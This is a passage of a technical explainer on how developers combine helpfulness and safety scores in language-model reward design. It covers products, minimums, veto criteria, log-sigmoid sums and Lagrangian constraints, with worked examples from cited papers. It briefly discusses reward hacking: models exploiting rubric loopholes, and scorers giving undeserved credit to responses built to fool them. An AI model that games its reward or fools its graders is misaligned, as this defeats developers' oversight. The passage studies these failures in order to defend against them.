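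*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores refusals directly, with a bonus on harmful prompts and an equal penalty on harmless ones. Helpfulness counts only for answers to harmless prompts, and only if the answer is better than the average of the model's other attempts. With a bonus of 1, and leaving helpfulness aside, the mixed second difference of refusing and harmfulness is 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2, so the reward contains the condition. However, the program recognises refusals by matching set phrases. On a harmful prompt, the safe partial answer and the harmful full answer are both non-refusals, so neither earns the bonus and both get the same reward.

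Both methods depend on correct prompt labels, as Rule-Based Rewards do.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a product for GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues, who described the method in August 2025, call it safe-completion training. For each response to a safety-related prompt, the reward is

r = h·s

A response that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, and a severe or definite violation has s = 0. Milder violations fall in between.

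Under this rule, extra helpfulness adds more reward when the response is safer. Raising the partial answer's helpfulness score by 0.1 adds 0.095 to its reward, while the same increase adds only 0.01 for an answer with a safety score of 0.1.

The tie between the harmful answer and the bare refusal is a weakness, because some requests have no safe answer and the model should refuse them. OpenAI's helpfulness score addresses this by counting both direct help, which does what the user asked, and indirect help, which serves the user's underlying goals, for instance through a clear explanation of the refusal or a safer alternative. A response can score highly on either. If a refusal with a good explanation had a helpfulness of 0.5, its combined score would also be 0.5, well above the harmful answer's.

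However, the product cancels all the credit for helpfulness only when the safety score is exactly zero, so it isn't a strict veto. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0.15 would earn 0.15 and still score higher than the bare refusal.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, keeping the rest of the training the same. They then took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. An automatic grader judged the safety of each response and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. Compared with refusal training, safe-completions gave these results:

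| User's apparent intent | Safety | Helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | Higher by more than 1 point |

The gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how the scale is defined. A hard refusal gets a 1 and a refusal that adds safety information gets a 2, so a model could gain a point just by adding that information to its refusals. The improvement on dual-use prompts is stronger evidence for the method, since those are the cases where a model can choose between a full and a partial answer.

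Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It also gave a third fewer responses that they considered clearly unsafe.

These results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores, because before reinforcement learning the safe-completion model also learned from different examples, which showed it when to answer fully, answer partly, or refuse with an alternative. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same examples with a weighted sum, which would have separated the two effects.

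### Taking the lower score

Taking the minimum of the two scores rewards a response only for improving the lower one, which is helpfulness for the partial answer and safety for the borderline answer. This rule is the same as the Choquet integral with μ = 0.

The rule assumes that a helpfulness of 0.6 is as good as a safety of 0.6, but two separately trained scorers need not agree on what 0.6 means. The alternative is to let safety set a fixed limit on the reward. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes such a rule, which *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) applies to a language model with four billion parameters:

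- Unsafe response: the lower of −10 and the helpfulness score
- Refusal: the lower of −5 and the helpfulness score
- Any other response: the helpfulness score

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Say the harmful answer scores 4, the partial answer 2 and the bare refusal −1. Applying the limits changes these scores to −10, 2 and −5, so the refusal no longer ties with the harmful answer. The ranking depends on the reward model's scale, since a safe but very poor answer with a score of −12 would rank below the harmful one.

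The report compares this rule with a reward for safety alone, using 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Two other models judged the responses, which the trained model wrote without a separate reasoning stage:

| Reward | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety alone | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
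| Limits on the helpfulness score | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The limits brought refusals down to 5.3%, but safety also fell compared with the safety-only reward, by about 2 points according to WildGuard and 13 according to the other judge. Part of the difference in refusals comes from the designers' choice to penalize refusing a harmful request as much as refusing a benign one.

A developer can also average some scores and multiply others. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a chatbot that offers emotional support. It averages three scores for how well the chatbot understands the user, then multiplies the average by a score for the choice of support strategy and another for the final reply. Suppose the understanding scores are all 0.9, the strategy score is 0.2 and the reply score is 0.5. A plain average of the five scores is 0.68, while the combined rule gives 0.9 × 0.2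 × 0.5 = 0.09. The product can't exceed its lowest factor, because no factor is above 1.

Ren and colleagues chose not to multiply all five scores because they expect that doing so would make training too sensitive to noise. The product would also shrink quickly. Five scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.33, while their rule gives 0.51. They note that putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make the scores mean the same thing, and they describe their rule as a practical choice.

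### The log-sigmoid sum

A sum can also behave much like a product if the developer transforms the scores before adding them. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives such a transformation from the Bradley-Terry model.

They begin by calling a response good if a person would prefer it to some reference response. With a reward model r and a reference whose reward is r_ref, the Bradley-Terry model gives

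P(good) = σ(r − r_ref)

The aim is a model that writes what the original model π₀ would have written if someone had kept only its good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response under this target is

target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

Training usually maximises the expected reward u minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is γ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The policy that does best under this objective is

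π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/γ)

With γ = 1, the two formulas match if exp(u) equals the probability of being good. The reward should therefore be

u = log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref)

For two properties, the aim is a response that is good on both. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability of both is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

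Adding the transformed rewards therefore amounts to a logical AND. Wang and colleagues compare two responses to show the difference from adding raw rewards:

| Response | Chance of being good on the first property | Chance on the second | Sum of raw rewards, relative to the references | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 0.99 | 4.39 | 0.45 |

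The raw sums are equal, so training on them leaves the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. Training on the transformed sum multiplies the probability of the even response relative to the uneven one by about 1.8 (0.81/0.4455).

The transformation also limits the extra reward for improving a response that is already good. If the chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, the raw reward makes the response about 10 times as likely, while the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely.

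The result depends on the reference. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", which are harmless in response to almost any prompt. These replies would set too low a standard for helpfulness, so for that score they took 64 responses to each prompt from the original model and used an estimate of the 85th-percentile reward. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with penalties of different strengths. At every strength, the transformed sum improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than the raw sum did, as measured by a separate evaluator model.

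For the four responses in the example, treating each score as a probability of being good gives totals of −2.30, −0.56, −2.30 and −0.73. These totals rank the responses in the same order as the product does, including the tie, but the mixed second difference is zero because the rule adds a separate function of each score. The agent who wanted to be healthy and wealthy showed the same distinction between ordinal and cardinal additivity.

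A sum can work here because each transformed term is at most zero, so more helpfulness can bring its own term closer to zero but can't cancel a negative safety term. The sum also penalizes a very low safety score much more than the product does. As safety falls to zero, the product falls to 0, which is only 0.57 below the partial answer's score, while the logarithm falls without limit. Small errors in very low scores therefore matter more. Reducing a safety score from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers its logarithm by 2.3, as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.1.

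### Separate scores do not settle the joint judgement

Multiplying the two probabilities to get a joint probability requires assuming that the judgements are independent. Wang and colleagues state that the problem has no general solution without some such assumption, because separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements are related.

The borderline answer shows how much this can matter. Suppose 80% of people would call it helpful and 60% would call it safe. The share who would call it both is at most 60%, if everyone who finds it safe also finds it helpful. It is at least 40%, if everyone who finds it unhelpful still finds it safe. In general,

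max(0, h + s − 1) ≤ P(helpful and safe) ≤ min(h, s)

so the minimum is the most optimistic estimate, and the product is the estimate under independence:

| Response | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful full answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Borderline answer | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

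The ranges for the partial and borderline answers overlap, so we can't tell from the separate scores which answer more people would find both helpful and safe.

On dual-use subjects, assuming independence is probably too optimistic. Some readers will think the technical details in the borderline answer would work, and judge it helpful but dangerous. Others will think the details are wrong, and judge it useless but safe. The two judgements are then negatively correlated, so the share of readers who judge the answer both helpful and safe is closer to 40% than to 48%.

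A developer can check this by asking the same people both questions about the same response and counting how many answer yes to both. Reviewers in OpenAI's study made a related joint judgement when they chose the response that better balanced helpfulness and safety, and they again preferred the safe-completion model.

### When one failed criterion vetoes the rest

A rubric may have dozens of scores instead of two, which gives a model many more ways to make up for a serious failure. The problem doesn't arise with a single criterion. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, the reward is then a pass-or-fail check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution. With more criteria, the designer has to decide which failures high scores on other criteria may offset.

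Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, give certain criteria a full veto:

reward = (share of all criteria that the response meets) × (product of the veto criteria, each 0 or 1)

A response that meets nine of ten criteria earns 0.9 if the failed one is ordinary and 0 if it is a veto criterion. Veto criteria can also be added during training, when a judge compares the highest-scoring response with a good one from GPT-4.1. If the highest-scoring response seems to have exploited a loophole, the judge can rewrite the criterion or add a veto against that exploit.

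*V-Rubrics* (2026) applies a veto to questions about images. If the judge confirms one of the listed pitfalls, the response loses its credit for the other criteria and for the final answer, even if that answer is correct.

A veto can also cover only part of the reward. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on four dimensions: their choice of tools, the inputs they give those tools, the safety of their replies and their helpfulness. An agent that breaks a strict rule in one dimension gets a penalty score for that dimension only. The reward is still a weighted average of all four scores, which each range from −1 to 1. If the penalty score is −1 and the weights are equal, an agent that uses a forbidden tool and is otherwise perfect earns (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

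They compared this with a stricter reward that depends on the type of prompt and multiplies pass-or-fail checks together. On a harmful request, for example, the agent earns 1 only if it refuses and uses no tools. For Qwen3-8B, the partial veto led to a lower average risk score than the strict reward (15.9% against 24.2%) and a similar score for ordinary tool use (79.5% against 80.8%). On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the strict reward left the agent unable to use tools properly. But the RUBAS reward also had much more detailed criteria, so the results don't show that a partial veto is better than a full one.

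*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the rule, because some of its comparisons keep the wording of every criterion the same. The baseline adds up scores for individual medical criteria. The alternative groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. The proposed method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as one that voids the group if the response delays urgent care.

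In a group, the value of meeting one criterion depends on whether the others are met. If the model meets two criteria in a group of three with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, raising its chance of meeting the third by 0.1 increases its expected score by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 of the group's weight. If both probabilities are 0.9, the increase is 0.081. A plain sum with equal weights gives 0.033 in both cases.

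Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how many points each reward changed by:

| Edit | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | -0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | -1.4 | -5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | -0.9 | -0.8 | -2.2 |

Under the sum, an answer that dropped the key advice but mentioned one more item would score higher. Grouping removed the reward for mentioning items but hardly changed the penalty for deleting the advice. One likely reason is that many groups had already failed on another criterion, so their scores could not fall further.

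The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on each reward. They measured coverage, which is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness, which is the score on separate criteria written by physicians:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
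| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

In one case, a user wrote that their baby had a fever. The model trained on the sum replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long text. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

The rule for combining criteria therefore accounts for about a third of the lost appropriateness, but every trained model remained well below the untrained one. Partial credit for each group and a single overall score did about as well as a strict veto, so the improvement didn't require a veto. In all these versions, no criterion earns points on its own. Grouping helped less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

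### Scale, thresholds and scoring errors

Rescaling or shifting the scores affects the sum and the product differently. Doubling every helpfulness score changes the ranking under an equally weighted sum as if the weights were 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety, so the borderline answer ranks above the partial one. Doubling doesn't change the ranking under a product, but adding a constant can. If 0.5 is added to every helpfulness score, the bare refusal and the harmful answer no longer tie, because the refusal scores 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.15.

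Multiplying raw Bradley-Terry rewards makes little sense, since only the differences between them matter. The developer first has to convert them to a scale with a meaningful zero, such as the probability of beating a reference response.

Rescaling scores within a group of responses before applying a threshold can make the same response pass or fail depending on the rest of the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* rescales scores within each group of responses to the same prompt, then treats a score below 0.5 on an essential criterion as a failure. Suppose the cut-off in the rescaling is also 0.5, and a response has a raw score of 0.6. If the group's raw scores run from 0.4 to 1, the response's rescaled score is 0.33, and the veto cancels its whole reward. If they run from 0.6 to 1, its rescaled score is 0.5, which counts as partly meeting the criterion.

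Scoring errors matter in both directions. The next table shows what happens in the example if the safety scorer overrates the harmful answer, giving it 0.3 instead of 0.1, or wrongly flags the partial answer, giving it 0.1 instead of 0.95:

| Rule | Harmful answer overrated | Partial answer wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.5/0.5 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.775 → 0.35 |
| Switch, untagged prompt | 0.10 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.10 |
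| Product | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.57 → 0.06 |
| Minimum | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.10 |

The first error most affects the switch, under which the harmful answer now ranks first among the four answers. Under the other rules, the harmful answer still ranks below the partial answer. With the second error, the partial answer keeps some credit under the sum but almost none under the other rules.

False alarms become more common as a designer adds veto criteria. If a scorer is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five criteria right only 77% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* used an average of about three criteria per response. Its scorer judged 95.0% of individual criteria correctly but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses.

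A scorer that is accurate on ordinary responses can still make errors that a model could exploit. The same scorer gave undeserved credit to 1.5% of irrelevant responses, 11.5% of responses with no final answer and 18.0% of responses designed to fool it. If a veto misses 18% of violations, a forbidden response that would otherwise earn 1 still earns 0.18 on average, which is more than the 0.1 a bare refusal earns under the product.

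To reduce such errors, the researchers had the language model only extract an answer from the response, without seeing the correct one, and used ordinary code to compare the two. When they let the model see the correct answer and other information it didn't need, undeserved credit for the deceptive responses rose from 18.0% to 22.4%, while accuracy on ordinary responses hardly changed.

Even with a perfect scorer, none of these rules lets a developer cap the rate of harmful answers across all prompts. Doing so requires a limit on the expected cost of the whole policy.

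## Stating the penalty as a constraint or a priority over a whole policy

An AI developer may want to limit how often something goes wrong, for instance to one harmful answer in a thousand. This requires averaging over the whole policy, and it matters whether the developer combines the objectives before or after averaging.

### Combining scores before or after averaging

Suppose a model responds to a dual-use request with the harmful full answer half the time and the bare refusal the other half. In the earlier example, the harmful answer scored 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and the refusal scored 0.1 and 1.0. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 for either response, so the policy averages 0.1. If a developer instead averages each score across responses before multiplying, helpfulness and safety are both 0.55, and their product is about 0.30. The policy's score is then three times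 as high, although every user still receives either the harmful answer or the unhelpful refusal.

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning has a name for each calculation. Let G₁ and G₂ be the total rewards for two objectives over one run of the task, and let f be the rule that combines them:

Expected scalarised return = average of f(G₁, G₂)

Scalarised expected return = f(average of G₁, average of G₂)

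The expected scalarised return and the scalarised expected return are equal when f is a weighted sum. Otherwise the designer has to choose between them based on who experiences the outcome. Someone who asks one question gets one answer, so the expected scalarised return better measures what happens to that person. The bus company is accountable for its record over a year, so the scalarised expected return fits its rule.

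For a language model that writes a single response, the expected scalarised return is the average of an ordinary reward, because f maps each response to one number. The products, switches and vetoes in the previous section all work this way.

Tasks with many steps are harder, since f applies to the total for the whole run. A designer might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0. An agent that maximises its expected total takes the toss, which averages 5.5. Maximising the expected square root of the total would fix this, since √5 is 2.24 and the toss averages only 1.66. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action, can produce such a curved version of the total for every possible run. (The proof assumes that each step of delay reduces a reward's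 value by no more than half.) Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, which the current state may not include. Adding the running total to the state would solve the problem, but it would create many more states.

### Compromises that a weighted sum never selects

Suppose three policies have average totals for helpfulness and safety of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so changing the weight can switch the choice between the first two policies but never selects the compromise, (4, 4).

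All three policies are on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another. A weighted sum can reach only the points on the outer edge of this front, so it cannot reach the compromise, which lies inside the straight line between the two extremes.

A policy that tosses a coin between the extremes averages (5, 5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives. Here is how four measures rate the policies:

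| Policy | Average totals | Equally weighted sum | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always helpful | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always safe | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The minimum of the averages, a scalarised expected return, ranks the coin toss first, even though that policy has a safety of 0 half the time. The average of the minimums, an expected scalarised return, ranks the compromise first, so a developer who wants every user to get a tolerable answer should take the minimum for each response before averaging. The equally weighted sum gives both extremes the same score of 5, so it can't favour the coin toss over them.

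### Which orderings one reward can reproduce

Skalse and Abate also ask when a single reward can replace several. Each objective i has its own reward Rᵢ and its own expected total Jᵢ(π), and the designer ranks policies by some rule that uses only these totals. They prove that if any Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order, then a weighted sum of the originals does too:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

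So if no weighted sum reproduces the designer's ranking, no Markovian reward does, however complicated its formula.

The proof relies on the fact that a policy affects an expected total only through how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If m(s, a) is this weighted frequency, then J is the sum of m(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in the frequencies. If two policies have the same totals on every original objective, the designer's rule ranks them equally, so the new reward must also give them equal totals. A linear function that stays fixed whenever several other linear functions stay fixed must be a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group's members.

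A coin toss offers a quick way to apply the theorem. Under any single reward, a toss between two policies earns the midpoint of their totals, so it can't rank above both of them. Several common rules break this requirement with the policies in the table:

| Rule for ranking policies | Always helpful (10, 0) | Always safe (0, 10) | Coin toss (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum | 0 | 0 | 5 |
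| Most objectives with a total of at least 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Most helpful among policies with safety of at least 5 | Fails the limit | 0 | 5 |

Lexicographic priority, which compares policies on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties, does place the coin toss between the extremes. A weighted sum still cannot represent it, because no finite weight on safety is high enough for every safety gap. If one policy is ahead by 10 on helpfulness and behind by 0.1 on safety, and helpfulness has a weight of 1, safety needs a weight above 100 for the sum to favor the safer policy. If the safety gap is 0.001, the weight must exceed 10,000.

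There are trivial exceptions, such as when safety is the lower total for every policy, so the minimum is always safety. The theorem also does not rule out rewards like helpfulness times safety on each response, because two policies with the same average helpfulness and the same average safety can have different average products.

Making the right policy optimal is far easier than getting the full ranking of policies right. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other makes the policy optimal. Skalse and Abate accept this but argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

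For the home robot, a reward of 1 for each correct action treats idling while everyone is awake and vacuuming beside a sleeper as equally bad mistakes, although they lose 2 and 4 respectively in the original table. Such a reward also requires the designer to know the best policy in advance. The reply is reasonable for a robot with four cells in its table, since training will find the optimum, but it is much weaker for a language model.

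Even the easier demand can be impossible to meet when more than one policy is acceptable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each of these, they prove that some tasks have no Markovian reward. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two states and must use each action in exactly one state. If its choice in one state doesn't affect how often it visits the other, the values V of the four policies satisfy

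V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2)

where V(1, 2) is the value of taking action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, then so do both unacceptable ones. This is the mixed second difference again, with two states in place of two features. Another example is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction but must always keep to the same one. A reward that depends only on its position can't express this rule, though one that also remembers the previous direction could.

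Letting acceptable policies differ in value sometimes helps. Suppose only the policy with value V(2, 2) is unacceptable. No reward makes the other three policies equally good and better than that one, but a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable policies score higher than the unacceptable one.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. At nearly every setting they tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples. It became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. But the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a language model's users.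 A task can also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura showing that constraints on several costs can pick out sets of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can.

### Turning a limit into a price

A constrained decision process has a reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep within limits:

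maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost and b is the limit on that cost. The cost function still has to contain the condition. If the home robot's cost counts all noise, the limit restricts vacuuming at any hour, so the designer has to define a cost that counts only noise beside a sleeper, using the same features as before.

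The usual way to solve such a problem is to give the cost a price, λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the resulting objective for language models as the average of

r(x, y) − λ·(c(x, y) − d)

where c is the cost of the response and d is the limit on the average cost. While λ stays fixed, this is an ordinary weighted sum. The training program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, gives the update as

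ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·J_C

Here J_C is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and α is the step size. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, an excess of 2 raises λ to about 1.22, and a shortfall of 2 lowers it to about 0.82. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive.

A small example shows what the price does. Suppose a model can give a harmful answer with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or a safe answer with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. Before training it gives each half the time. With the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, at a strength of 1, the odds of a harmful answer after training are exp(2 − 2λ):

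| Price λ | Harmful answers | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2.1 | 10% | -0.8 |

A developer who wants at most 10% of answers to be harmful sets the limit at −0.8, which requires a penalty weight of 2.1. If the original model had given the harmful answer only 10% of the time, a weight of 1 would have met the same limit. The developer can set the limit from the target rate alone, but the weight needed to meet it also depends on the model and the prompts.

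In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove that this works in general when training penalizes moving away from the original model and some policy stays strictly under the limit. The average penalty c never rises as its weight λ increases, so a program can find the right λ by repeatedly halving its search range. At that λ, the best policy for the single reward r − λc is the constrained optimum. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the reward has the right best policy for one limit, one model and one mix of prompts, but doesn't rank all the other policies as the constraint would.

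Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the calculated λ was 0.6. Lower values broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. But a GPT-4o-mini judge rated the responses about the same at every value of λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that this judge doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separately trained scorers. Another possible reason is that the differences measured by the scorers were too small to matter in practice.

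### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) brought constrained reinforcement learning to language models. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Splitting the question made their answers more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

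They used these data to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no meaningful zero, so a limit of zero would be meaningless. They therefore also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels. Its training loss includes an imaginary response on the border of safety with a cost of zero, so that harmful responses should get positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

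Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. In the small example above, a d of zero would allow half of all answers to be harmful.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a model that often answered harmful requests. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to the test prompts harmful before the first round and 2.45% after the third. On the Elo scale used in chess, human ratings of the model rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because every round also added new human judgements, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful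 answers.

A more direct test compared Safe RLHF's changing penalty weight with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. According to a GPT-4 judge, the very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even 1 and 2 did less well than Safe RLHF. Since some fixed weight should in theory match the constrained optimum, the advantage may come from finding a weight between the tested ones, or from changing it as the model improves. Either would be useful in practice, because a developer doesn't know the right weight beforehand. Safe RLHF also gave the best balance in the LARA experiments, where it was a baseline.

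### What an average can hide

Suppose 90% of a model's responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9. The average cost is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the model meets an average-cost limit of zero, although one response in ten is seriously harmful. If the safe responses became even safer, with a cost of −2, the model could give harmful responses 18% of the time and still meet the limit.

Different measures of the same costs catch different problems. All three of these policies have an average cost of zero:

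| Costs | Harmful responses | Average of the worst 10% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1 on 50%, +1 on 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| -1 on 90%, +9 on 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| -1 on 99.9%, +999 on 0.1% | 0.1% | 9 | 99 |

A developer can limit the rate of harm by setting the penalty to 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Safe responses then can't make up for harmful ones, but the limit ignores how severe the harm is. The average harm of the worst few percent of responses, known as conditional value at risk, accounts for severity.

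An overall limit can also lose the condition that the penalty was meant to express. Suppose 10% of prompts are about dangerous subjects and the developer allows harmful answers to 5% of all prompts. The model can then answer half of the dangerous prompts harmfully. If dangerous prompts fall to 5% of the total, it can answer all of them harmfully and still comply. The developer can fix this by setting a separate limit for dangerous prompts, since a constrained decision process can have several constraints, but this requires reliable labels for which prompts are dangerous.

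Sampling is another source of error. A developer measures the average cost on a finite number of responses, and the true average may be higher. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It first trains the model with a deliberately strict limit, on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then measures the costs of the trained model's responses to n prompts that it kept out of training, and calculates an upper bound on the true average:

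upper bound = average + t × (standard deviation / √n)

The number t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on how confident the developer wants to be. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model. This keeps the probability of returning a model whose true average breaks the limit at or below a level the developer chooses, such as 10%.

This guarantee still applies to the average cost. A model whose costs are −1 on 92% of responses and +9 on the other 8% has an average cost of −0.2. On a typical sample of 100 responses, the 90% upper bound on that average would be about 0.15, and the model would fail. On a typical sample of 1,000, the bound would be about −0.09, and the model would pass. The larger sample makes the developer more certain about the average, but the model still gives a seriously harmful response 8% of the time.

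In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the safety limit. This is good evidence of a low failure rate, since a method that failed 10% of the time would have only about a 4% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure. But every trained model also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models. Chittepu and colleagues separately compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF under stricter limits, with only one run per limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF met those of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12.

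A GPT-4 judge also preferred the HC-RLHF model to the Safe RLHF model on 100 test prompts, by 55% to 30% on helpfulness and 46% to 29% on harmlessness, with the rest ties. The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and it covers only the cost model's scores, which may differ from the real harm.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) deals with rare severe harms more directly. Its method, RAD, sorts a policy's costs from lowest to highest and compares them, position by position, with a reference policy's sorted costs. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any position, the new policy is at least as safe as the reference by every measure in the table above. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

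Training needs something easier to optimise, so RAD adds up the new policy's improvements at the positions where it does better than the reference, and requires the total to reach some minimum. Reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee dominance, as the paper acknowledges. If every response of the reference policy costs 0, the policy with costs of −1 on 90% of responses and +9 on 10% has a total of 0.9, because the higher costs on the worst 10% aren't subtracted. RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. If all the weight were on the worst 10%, this policy's total would be 0.

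In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, RAD made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did and remained competitive on helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside its training data.

### Giving safety strict priority

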